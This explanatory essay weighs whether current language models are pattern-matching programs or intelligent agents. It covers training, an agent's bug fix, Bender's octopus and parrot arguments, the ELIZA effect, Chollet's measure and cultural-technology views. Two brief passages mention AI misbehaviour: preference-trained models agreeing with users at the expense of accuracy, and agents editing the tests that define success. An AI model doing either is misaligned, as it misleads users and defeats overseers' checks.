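# Are current AI systems pattern-matching programs or intelligent agents?

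## What the question asks and how current systems work

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other current AI systems run on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. The people who study and build these systems disagree about whether they are intelligent agents. Critics hold that a language model reproduces patterns in human-written text (some call it a "stochastic parrot"), that it cannot set its own tasks or criteria for success, and that it needs constant supervision. Others hold that these systems already show general intelligence and act as agents once someone gives them a task and some tools.

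This dispute combines several questions, including whether current AI systems are intelligent and whether they are agents, and people answer them differently. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites Luciano Floridi's view that current systems display a new form of agency without any human-like intelligence. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran suggested nearly the reverse at a symposium in May 2026, that they have intelligence without agency. Neither view fits a choice between "pattern matcher" and "intelligent agent".

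One question is what the system computes. Two machines can give the same answer to a sum, one by looking it up and the other by adding, so the answer alone does not show which method a machine used. A second question is how far the system's competence extends, and the answer goes out of date quickly. Mukunda (2026) recounts in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that three years after OpenAI described its models as good at grade-school mathematics, the company announced that they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A third question is whose goals the system serves. A system could solve every open problem in mathematics and still work only on the ones people give it. The last question is how much people can leave it to do alone, which depends on how often it fails and how much harm a failure does. Intelligence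 alone does not settle this, since people supervise even a gifted trainee surgeon but leave a dishwasher to run by itself.

Whether a system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, is a separate question, and answering it would not show whether the system can repair software or who chose its goals. List treats agency as something observers can describe from outside and consciousness as something that exists only from the inside, so either could in principle occur without the other. Some philosophers disagree and hold that agency requires consciousness. At the 2026 symposium, the computer scientist Tegan Maharaj argued for keeping the two apart on practical grounds, because researchers can measure goal-directedness or long-term planning but have no accepted computational equivalent of consciousness.

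### Next-token prediction

Before a language model processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model calculates, for every token in that vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, uses the opening "The study found that" as an example. A model might give these probabilities:

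| Next word | Probability | Penalty in training if this word really came next |
|---|---|---|
| participants | 8% | 2.53 |
| women | 6% | 2.81 |
| men | 5% | 3.00 |
| students | 3% | 3.51 |
| all other tokens together | 78% | depends on the token |

To write text, the software picks one token from this distribution. Always picking the most likely token produces dull, repetitive prose, so most systems draw at random after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. This raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and "participants" is 8/3, or about 2.7, times as likely as "students". At τ = 0.5 the probabilities are squared before rescaling, so the ratio becomes 64/9, or about 7.1. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer version,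 such as "The study found that participants", to get a new distribution. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the text.

The last column of the table shows how a model learns. During training the real next word is known, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. If the model gave "students" a probability of 3% and that is the next word in the original text, the penalty is 3.51. At 50% it would have been 0.69. After each batch of text, the training code slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. This procedure doesn't specify how the network should arrive at good probabilities, so the network might store phrases or work something out.

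### The stages of training

Pretraining applies this procedure to very large amounts of mostly human-written text. Dolma, a dataset published in full, holds three trillion tokens, of which 85.3% come from a public archive of web pages. The model guesses each next token, but the training code puts the real one in place before moving on, so the model's guesses never affect the text it sees next. The resulting model does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

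Developers therefore train the model further to follow instructions. They start with examples of requests paired with good replies, and the model learns to predict the replies. People wrote roughly 13,000 of these examples for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way. Developers now often use millions, many of them written by other models. Next, the model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second network learns to predict those rankings, and its scores steer further training. At this stage the model learns from its own answers, judged by what people prefer. One side effect, Barolo notes, is that models trained this way tend to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

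Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the human judge with an automatic check. Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 23. The model writes sixteen attempts, each with its working, and four of them end in the correct answer, 391. The training code makes the token choices in those four more probable and the choices in the other twelve less probable. For a programming task, the check runs the model's code against a set of tests. People supply the tasks and the checks, sometimes with help from other models, and often a small starting set of worked examples. The model produces the solutions, which need not resemble anything a person has written.

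This last stage changes what "it only predicts the next word" can mean. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer estimate how a human author would continue, because training has also rewarded whatever passed the check. Every attempt still starts from what the model learned in pretraining, and researchers disagree about how far later training takes it beyond that.

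### In what sense the result is a program

A language model is a program in the sense that a computer executes it. People write the training code, the code that carries out the network's multiplications and additions, and the scaffold, which is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a stopping rule. None of that code contains a rule of French grammar or a method for finding bugs. Any such rules or methods the model has are in its weights, whose values no programmer chose. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, has 405 billion weights arranged in 126 layers.

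If tax software applies the wrong rate, a programmer can find the line of code that contains the rate and correct it, but there is no such line when a language model gets a tax question wrong.

The old objection that a computer can do only what its programmers told it to do applies to a different kind of program from current AI models. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, call the picture behind it increasingly out of date, since models learn from large amounts of data through fairly generic algorithms and show some ability to generalise to new uses. They also grant that most current systems are still, at bottom, token-prediction machines built on statistics. A critic can accept all of this and make a stronger objection, that the rules these models follow come largely from human text, even if programmers did not write them.

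### How an agent fixes a bug

On its own, a model takes in text and returns text. Its weights stay fixed while people use it, and it keeps nothing from one run to the next unless software feeds the earlier text back in. In engineering, an agent is a system that chooses actions in a loop, observes the results and continues towards a given goal. The loop comes from the scaffold, which is the software around the model.

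1. A developer types an instruction: find out why the form rejects this date, fix it, and make sure that all the tests pass. The scaffold puts this in front of the model together with standing instructions, any notes that the project keeps for agents, and a list of tools for searching files, reading them, editing them and running the tests.
2. The model's output is a short piece of structured text that names the search tool and the word "February".
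3. The model cannot search anything itself. The scaffold recognises the text as a tool call and runs the search.
4. The scaffold adds the result, a list of three files, to the end of the text and runs the model again.
5. The next outputs open one of the files, where February always has 28 days, and change the code to allow 29 whenever the year divides by four. Another tool call runs the tests. Of 42 tests, 41 pass. The failing one checks the year 1900, which divides by four but was not a leap year. With that result in its input, the model produces a second edit with an exception for century years.
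6. All 42 tests pass. The next output contains a summary and no tool call, and the scaffold treats that as the signal to stop. It would also have stopped at a limit on steps or spending. The developer reads the change and approves it.

The developer set the goal, and the makers of the scaffold supplied the tools. The criteria for success came from whoever wrote the 42 tests and from the developer, whose approval was also needed. The model decided where to look, what to change, and what to do about the year 1900. Chai and Railton similarly describe current agents in general as having freedom to form sub-goals and carry out plans, while people mostly set the end goals.

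That freedom separates such a system from older automation. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) writes, "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." Software that keeps a data centre in a desired state can also run for months by itself, but a developer decided which corrections it could make before it started. No one had written down the steps that fixed the leap-year bug. Foster adds that an agent's interfaces, permissions and computing budget still limit it.

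The line between goal and route is less clear than the example suggests. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that an agent adding a feature to a website also determines how long the feature keeps users' data and whether personal details end up in a log file, and that nobody may have made those choices deliberately. They also advise teams to watch for changes to the tests. An agent with permission to edit every file in a project can also edit the tests that define success.

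### What "pattern matching" can mean

The charge that models merely match patterns has at least three readings, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

In the most literal sense, pattern matching means retrieving stored text. The model has seen the question, or something very close to it, and returns the answer that came with it. Researchers can test for this by altering the question, and the experiments in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) did so by changing the numbers in test problems. When the models had to answer without writing out fresh reasoning, about 30% of their replies still matched the answer to the original problem, which suggests memorization. When they could write out fresh reasoning, the share fell, to below 20% in most languages for the largest model. Rewording the problems hurt performance much less than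 changing the numbers, and the models usually still found the right answer within ten tries. The models seem to retrieve some answers, but retrieval cannot account for most of what they got right.

The charge can also mean that a model applies many shallow rules of thumb, which work on familiar material but fail when the wording or formatting changes. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gathers earlier findings of this kind. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to learn that B is A, and small formatting changes that preserved the meaning could drastically change accuracy. The criticism could apply to such a model even if it answered questions it had never seen.

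In the broadest sense, pattern matching means applying any learned regularity. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, treats a model as a fixed mapping from a context to probabilities for the next token. On this account, what looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities in that mapping, with no explicit logical machinery and no guarantee of consistency. The description is fair, and the missing guarantee matters to anyone who relies on the output, but the description does much less to distinguish models from people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that both people and language models rely on pattern matching for everyday reasoning about causes, because it suits the problems they usually face. And if any learned regularity counts as a pattern, no performance, however good, could show that a system does more than match patterns.

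There may be no sharp line between pattern-matching programs and intelligent agents. According to *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), next-token training can produce anything from statistical pattern recognition to step-by-step reasoning, depending on the training data. Reasoning emerges when each step in the data depends only on the current state, not the whole history, much as the next line of a calculation depends only on the line above.

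### What "agent" can mean

In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators. For software, keystrokes and file contents can be sensory input, and writing a file counts as an action. Mathematically, an agent's behaviour is a function f: P\* → A that maps its whole history of perceptions (P\*) to an action (A). The designer typically devises the performance measure used to judge how good the results are.

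The definition is deliberately wide. Russell and Norvig point out that even a pocket calculator fits it, as an agent that chooses to display 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =", though viewing calculators this way doesn't help anyone understand them. They offer the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems and do not claim that it divides the world into agents and everything else. In their usage, an agent lacks "autonomy" to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. A vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt collects therefore gains autonomy, even though it never chooses to clean.

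In the philosophical sense, an agent acts for purposes that are its own and not only assigned to it. Philosophers commonly explain an action by the agent's beliefs, desires and reasons, but *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that AI agents are not known to have such mental states. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued at the 2026 symposium that agency requires interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness, and that AI agents have the first two but their goals still come from outside. Several other speakers preferred to describe agency in degrees or levels rather than set a single threshold.

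A thermostat is an agent in the textbook sense but not in the philosophical one. It senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which is enough for the textbooks. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from Russell and Norvig's book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, describes the thermostat as having a built-in preference for a pleasant room and notes that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer. Where the preferences come from doesn't matter in the engineering sense, but the philosophical sense excludes the thermostat because it has no purpose beyond the one someone built into it.

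A chess program is a harder case because it does something like deliberating. It considers the legal moves, scores them with an objective function and plays the best one. List notes that we can describe all this as a rule that takes each board position to the next, without mentioning choice or losing anything of value. His test is whether the language of goals and choices explains a system's behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do, so he would not call the program a choice-making agent in the sense that matters for free will.

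The agent that fixed the leap-year bug easily meets the engineering definition. It fails Cossette-Lefebvre's condition because the developer set the goal. It has a better case under List's test, which does not depend on where a goal came from. The fact that the agent's first edit broke the test for 1900 explains its second edit better than a list of several hundred billion weights would.

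## The view that models only reproduce patterns in human text

Some critics think that saying the model "decided" to make the leap-year repair already concedes too much. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to any wording that implies software has a mind. They write that a chatbot does not answer questions, make mistakes or make things up. Examples of good performance don't answer their objection, because they hold that even flawless execution of a task people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent.

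Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, helped develop most of the arguments for this view, the best known of which is a thought experiment about an octopus.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place.

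The octopus handles small talk well because such messages are mainly social and only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often sent in reply to similar messages, and A may well accept that. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here because useful advice requires connecting the words to actual sticks and bears. When they gave A's question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

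The argument behind the story depends on how they define two terms. Form is any observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, which is a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that the expression can evoke. "Open the window!" is an expression, and the wish that the listener open a particular window is an intent. Set out in steps, the argument is:

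1. Meaning connects expressions to something outside language, namely what speakers are trying to get across.
2. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it.
3. The training data of a language model contains only expressions.
4. Nobody could learn from expressions alone which intents go with them, however much text there is and however capable the learner.
5. So a system trained only on text does not learn meaning, and does not understand the text it processes.

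Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. To support it, Bender and Koller describe a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model never sees a program run, and then someone asks it to run one. They admit that the test is ridiculous, but say this is because the training data lacks what the task requires.

They also cite research on children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Short sessions with a Mandarin speaker taught infants in English-speaking homes to distinguish Mandarin sounds, but Mandarin television and radio did not. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence for premise 4, which covers every possible learner, including one that reads far more text than any child could hear.

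### What text can carry

The usual reply to premise 4 is that text carries a great deal of information about the world, because people wrote it about the world. Suppose that a collection of documents gives the straight-line distance between every pair of fifty towns and nothing else about them. A reader who had never visited the towns could still draw the map, because only one arrangement of fifty points fits all 1,225 distances, apart from rotations and mirror images. If some distances were missing from the documents, a network that had something like this map inside it could predict them. Researchers have found some representations of this kind inside models.

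The example is also consistent with part of the critics' view. The distances alone don't determine which way is north or connect a dot on the map to a real place. Bender and Koller accept that whatever the octopus learns reflects the speakers' intents, and that neural networks capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but they deny that this is enough to know what words mean. In their view, more documents mentioning rivers and sunrises would only add words that nobody has connected to anything. Defenders can answer that a sufficiently detailed structure fits the real world and almost nothing else, so the structure itself connects the words to the world. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether knowing how everything relates to everything else amounts to knowing what words mean.

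Bender and Koller also make a practical prediction, which has held up less well. They argue that, because people constantly have new things to say, an octopus that hasn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner that picks up general regularities can respond to messages it has never seen, just as people can do sums whose answers they haven't memorised. A current chatbot gives sensible advice on fending off a bear with sticks, though it has much more to learn from than the octopus, since its training text includes survival guides as well as two people's chat.

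A critic can respond that giving such advice does not require understanding after all. Bender and Koller argue similarly about translation. Some models learn to translate using separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these models ever matched ordinary translation systems, their argument would imply that accurate translation does not require understanding. That may be true. But if every success shows only that the task didn't require understanding, then failing to give advice about the bear was never evidence of a lack of understanding, and their case depends on how they define meaning.

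### Learning from more than text

Premise 3, that the training data contains only expressions, was true of GPT-2 but is false of today's leading models. Developers train these models on images paired with descriptions as well as on text. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds information about whether an attempt worked. In many of those tasks, the model also receives the results of the tools it calls.

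Bender and Koller foresaw this reply and accepted much of it. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, and say their argument does not cover systems whose training includes more than form. Colleagues had pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that specify the output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

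Reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which uses automatic tests, now does something very close to that. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, so a model that can reliably work out what unfamiliar programs will do has learned meaning in their sense. So by their own definition, the octopus argument no longer applies to the leading models when it comes to programming languages.

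English is a harder case. A captioned photograph links the word "dog" to something outside language, a pattern of pixels, but not to what a speaker wants. People's rankings of a model's answers come closer, since they carry some information about what people wanted when they typed a request. A critic can reply that all this is a poor substitute for living among the things people talk about. Some people outside linguistics share the worry. The podcast notes for Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI and XR* (2026) cite a 2023 talk in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that language models need sensory grounding to understand anything. But how much grounding is enough is a question of degree, and the original argument was that a system trained on text could not learn meaning even in principle.

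### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) about the problems with building ever larger language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from web text. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning".

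The last part of the definition repeats the conclusion of the octopus argument. The part about stitching is a claim about how the model works, and either part could be true without the other. For example, a model might multiply numbers by a general method instead of stitching, and still have no intention of telling anyone anything.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that high test scores do not show understanding, and they cite experiments that removed accidental clues from the tests. Bender and Koller describe two of these, both on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of whether it could follow an argument. Researchers then added a negated version of each example, so that particular words no longer gave the answer away, and its score fell to chance. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on how many words the two sentences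 shared. It scored well below chance on examples built to defeat this shortcut.

The best reply to this view distinguishes the target a network is trained on from the method it learns. "It only predicts the next word" describes the target but doesn't specify the method. For example, a network might have to complete the text "417 × 286 =". There are 810,000 possible products of this kind for three-digit numbers and 81 million for four-digit numbers. A network could store some of them, but it could get the rest right only with something that works like multiplication, and training favours whatever reduces prediction errors. Similarly, natural selection produced the eye by favouring whatever leaves more offspring, but that doesn't explain how an eye focuses.

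This reply is an objection to the parrot definition's assumption that a system trained to predict text must do so by recombining text. Also, in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, predicting the next word is no longer the training target.

Critics can reasonably reply that showing a network could learn a real method does not show that it did. BERT could have learned one too, but it learned to count shared words instead. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that claims about what models can do extrapolate from performance on a limited set of test questions, and that they are unsupported without a theory of how a system produces its outputs. She instead explains "reasoning" as a mismatch between what the system does, which is to model how words are distributed in text, and what testers read into the output.

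She is right that anyone who says a model reasons should have evidence of how it gets its answers. But "stitching together" is also a claim about how the model gets its answers, so it needs the same kind of evidence. Results from BERT can't provide that evidence for models built eight years later with different training.

Another reply is that people also only reproduce patterns. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender treats the tweet as another use of the metaphor that the brain is a computer, and points out that such metaphors have often changed. Descartes compared the nervous system to machines driven by water, and in the nineteenth century Herbert Spencer compared the brain to a piano. Altman's tweet gives no argument for the computer metaphor. Bender's history shows that people don't have to think of the brain as a computer, but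 it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong.

Roberto Pieraccini, who was among those promising natural spoken dialogue with machines in the 1990s, disagrees with those who dismiss language models as parrots but shares many of the sceptics' concerns about their limits. In *The AI Illusion* (2026), he calls language models one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing, but expects other kinds of models to replace them eventually.

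### The ELIZA effect

Critics who say that models understand nothing need to explain why so many users think they do. Their explanation goes back to ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules. One turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Another responded to the word "everybody" by asking who in particular the user was thinking of. In its best-known version, ELIZA played the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions, so it needed almost no knowledge of the world.

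Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. But his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and some psychologists were excited about using it to make therapy more widely available. The tendency to credit a computer with understanding because it produces fluent language became known as the ELIZA effect.

Bender traces the effect to the way people understand each other. Readers use their beliefs about the writer, as well as the words, to work out what that person must have been trying to convey. This requires them to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do it by reflex, even when no mind produced the text. In the octopus story, A supplies all the meaning of "Cool idea, great job!" Bender and Inie add that companies strengthen the illusion by giving their products a chat window and having them use the word "I".

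Fluency can also hide errors, because a reader can't tell from a fluent translation alone that the original meant something else. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

People imagine a mind behind fluent text whether or not there is one, a tendency called the ELIZA effect. This tendency is a good reason to distrust the impression of a mind that a conversation with a model leaves, but it doesn't show that the impression is false. People also imagine a mind behind text written by other people, and they are usually right.

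The claim that the appearance of competence comes from the audience also doesn't explain results that no human reader judges. When software runs a program against 42 tests, or a proof checker verifies each step of a proof, no sympathetic reader fills in the gaps. ELIZA would have failed every such test. The critics can accept that the competence is real and still deny that it amounts to thought, as Bender and Inie do when they say that even a flawless performance would not be enough.

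People who hold this view can also object to the vocabulary used to describe AI. Bender and Inie quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding. This is sensible advice, and it leaves open the possibility that someone will show that a program does implement some part of understanding.

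### Whether "AI" names one thing

Bender's 2026 article goes further, arguing that "artificial intelligence", the subject of the debate, has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her account, John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would appeal to funders and cover the varied problems they hoped to study at a summer project in 1956. People now apply the term to software that predicts the shapes of proteins, plays chess, translates, transcribes speech, recommends products, matches photographs of faces or generates text. She writes that grouping these together suggests that one flexible technology does them all, when "in fact, these are all separate systems", each built for its own purpose.

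This is correct for much of her list. A good chatbot is no evidence that other software can tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal, yet sellers of such software benefit when buyers think of both as "AI".

Bender lists translation and text generation as separate items, which is wrong as a description of the leading language models. One such model, with a single set of weights, can hold a conversation, translate it into Hungarian, write a program and prove a theorem. She distinguishes a general-purpose algorithm, which developers train separately for each task, from a general learner that would be as flexible as a person. A model that does many tasks with the same weights is more general than that algorithm, whether or not it approaches a person's flexibility.

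Even if such a model is built only to produce text, as she could reply, it is hardly narrow, because text includes software, proofs, legal advice and the commands that operate other programs.

She also objects to the word "intelligence", which she calls an ill-defined concept with roots in race science and in the idea that a single number can capture a person's mental abilities. Comparisons with people don't give her a clear definition either, because a system might count as AI if it does something that previously only people could do, or only if it can do anything that people can do. She therefore declines to define the term.

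The history is a reason for caution about ranking people. But if "intelligent" has no clear meaning, the claim that a model is intelligent and the claim that it isn't are both unclear. Anyone making either claim needs to say what would count as intelligent.

### Skill and intelligence

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, including ones that neither the system nor its makers prepared for. He distinguished this from skill, which is how well a system performs a task. The distinction helps make sense of a verdict like that of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Afifi-Sabet (2026) quotes in *QOTD* as saying that deep learning has produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence".

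His formal definition has several weightings, but its core is a ratio, averaged over a range of tasks:

intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has already practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning.

Suppose two systems learn to play a new card game equally well. The generalisation difficulty is 10 units for both, but one needed 5 units of priors and experience and the other needed 5,000. Dividing the difficulty by the priors and experience gives scores of 2 and 0.002, so by this measure the first system is a thousand times as intelligent as the second, despite their equal skill.

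This is why high scores after vast training do not refute Chollet. ARC Prize, an organisation that promotes tests based on his definition of intelligence, explains that developers with unlimited data can give a model as much skill as they like. A model trained on millions of programming problems may be excellent at programming without being quick to learn anything else. But the high scores don't show that it is slow to learn, either. To find out, researchers have to give it unfamiliar tasks with few examples, which is the idea behind Chollet's ARC puzzles.

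Chollet's objection is different from Bender's. He thinks intelligence can be defined and that a machine could have it. A system that learned new skills as efficiently as a person would meet ARC Prize's standard for artificial general intelligence, but Bender could still say it attached no meaning to its words.

The most direct reply is that intelligence is not the same thing as efficient learning. The speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a written dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accept that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence, but one of them doubts that the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. Many people would call someone who could solve any problem in physics intelligent without asking how long the training took. ARC Prize answers that performance on particular tasks is a poor guide to general ability, and for the same reason rejects the popular definition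 of general intelligence as the ability to automate most economically valuable work.

Another reply is that people also start with an advantage, since a child who learns a game in ten minutes already has abilities that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Chollet's formula accounts for this by counting priors as well as experience, so a fair comparison has to give the person and the machine similar starting knowledge. This is difficult with a language model because only training relevant to the task should count, and nobody knows how to determine how much of the training is relevant when a model has been trained on trillions of tokens.

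## The view that models are a cultural technology

People wrote most of those trillions of tokens, and some critics think this is the most important fact about a language model. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compare large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, all of which let people use what other people know. They think that people who debate models as intelligent agents are mistaken about what kind of thing a model is, much as they would be if they debated the intelligence of a library catalogue.

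Proponents of this view think the technology's effects could be as large as those of print. The literary scholar Ted Underwood calls their view a "somewhat more positive response" than the charge that models are parrots. The proponents see no reason in principle why a machine could not be an intelligent agent one day, but they don't expect bigger models to achieve this. People and other animals perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. The proponents think large AI models do none of this.

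### Lossy summaries

Market prices illustrate what Farrell and colleagues mean by a social technology. Suppose frost destroys a third of one country's coffee crop. The price rises, and cafés on other continents buy less coffee, though nobody there has heard about the frost. The price is useful because it leaves almost everything out, but that also means nobody can tell from it whether frost, a strike or growing demand for espresso caused the rise. Farrell and colleagues call such a summary lossy.

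A summary can omit things that matter a great deal. Prices leave out the harm from carbon emissions unless a government adds it with a tax. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where the market sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners mixed good grain with worse until the blend barely qualified for a higher grade, and the farmers who had sold them the grain lost out.

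On this view, a model's weights are a lossy summary of human text. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains that the model can respond to a prompt nobody has typed before because it treats contexts that look different as similar and gives them similar continuations. It therefore ignores some distinctions, which may be important to a particular user. Someone who asks for a job application letter is, in effect, drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. The result will probably suit a common kind of job better than a rare one, because the summary is most accurate where there was the most text.

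This account fits pretraining better than it fits later training. Farrell and colleagues say that models make things up because they have no conception of truth and simply sample from what they have learned. But a model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks no longer simply samples from human text. Shalizi recognises in a footnote that developers can train a model towards a different distribution, and thinks the possibilities are huge. The word "summary" becomes less accurate as developers do more of this training.

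### Imitation and innovation

The view also leads to predictions about what models can do. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, distinguish imitation, which passes on what people already know, from innovation, which finds out something new about the world. Culture needs both, since there would be nothing to imitate if nobody innovated. They expected models to be good at imitation and poor at innovation, and tested this with problems about tools.

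In one problem, the task is to draw a circle without a compass, and the options are a ruler, a teapot with a round base, and a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the ruler is no help here. For the innovation score, participants chose an object to draw the circle with, and for the imitation score, they chose the object that went best with a compass. The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. The models answered each question six times, with the options in a different order each time. Guessing would score about 33%.

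| | Imitation: which object goes with the tool | Innovation: which object does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

All five models did worse at innovation than at imitation, as Yiu and colleagues had predicted. The oldest OpenAI model scored far below chance on innovation, as one would expect if word associations repeatedly led it to choose the ruler. The result for GPT-4 is much weaker evidence. GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, but the standard errors of the two scores imply an uncertainty of about 5.3 points in that difference, so the difference could be due to chance.

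These models are very old by the field's standards. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote twenty new problems of the same kind to avoid contamination, and made them harder by adding a second misleading object. When prompted to assess each object before choosing, GPT-4o scored 85%, within a point of the average for 100 adults. It identified that a wig could sweep a floor and that a swimming cap could carry water, both of which GPT-3.5 nearly always failed to do. When it had to name an object immediately, GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points below the adults.

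They also dispute how Yiu and colleagues interpreted the original scores. The gap between adults and children was larger than the gap between children and GPT-4, yet nobody concluded that children cannot innovate.

GPT-4o still tended to get one problem wrong, which was how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. 80% of the adults chose the ruler, while the model tended to choose a peeler because rulers aren't sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that one may need to have handled rulers and cucumbers to know that a thin, hard edge is enough. They tested no children, and GPT-4o is now an old model too.

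Gopnik's other main test uses a machine that lights up when someone puts the right objects on it. Four-year-olds work out which objects matter by trying them. In the 2023 paper, language models given the children's results in words could not work out the rule. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues let adults and newer models run their own tests on a similar machine. There were four objects, and the machine needed either any one of the right objects (an OR rule) or all of them together (an AND rule). With 16 possible sets of objects and two rules, there were 32 hypotheses. The AND rule is harder because single objects do nothing, and a success with two objects doesn't show whether both were necessary.

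GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 AND trials and in all 24 OR trials. Among the adults, 34 of 51 succeeded with the AND rule and 48 of 51 with the OR rule. Other models did much worse. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved every OR trial but only 8 of the 24 AND trials. For the AND rule, GPT-5's successful runs took 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues stress that the best human explorers were still more efficient, needing an average of 8.5.

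The prediction that models would fail at this kind of discovery has therefore not held up for the best of them. The models may have seen the task in training, since researchers have published studies with such machines for two decades, and Yiu and colleagues found that some models cited the team's earlier papers when answering. The comparison with children remains open because Samiei and colleagues tested only adults. In earlier studies, preschoolers accepted AND rules more readily than adults did. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that model agents share the adults' bias towards OR rules. If so, the models differ from children in the same way adults do, and this difference can't be a reason to deny that the models are intelligent.

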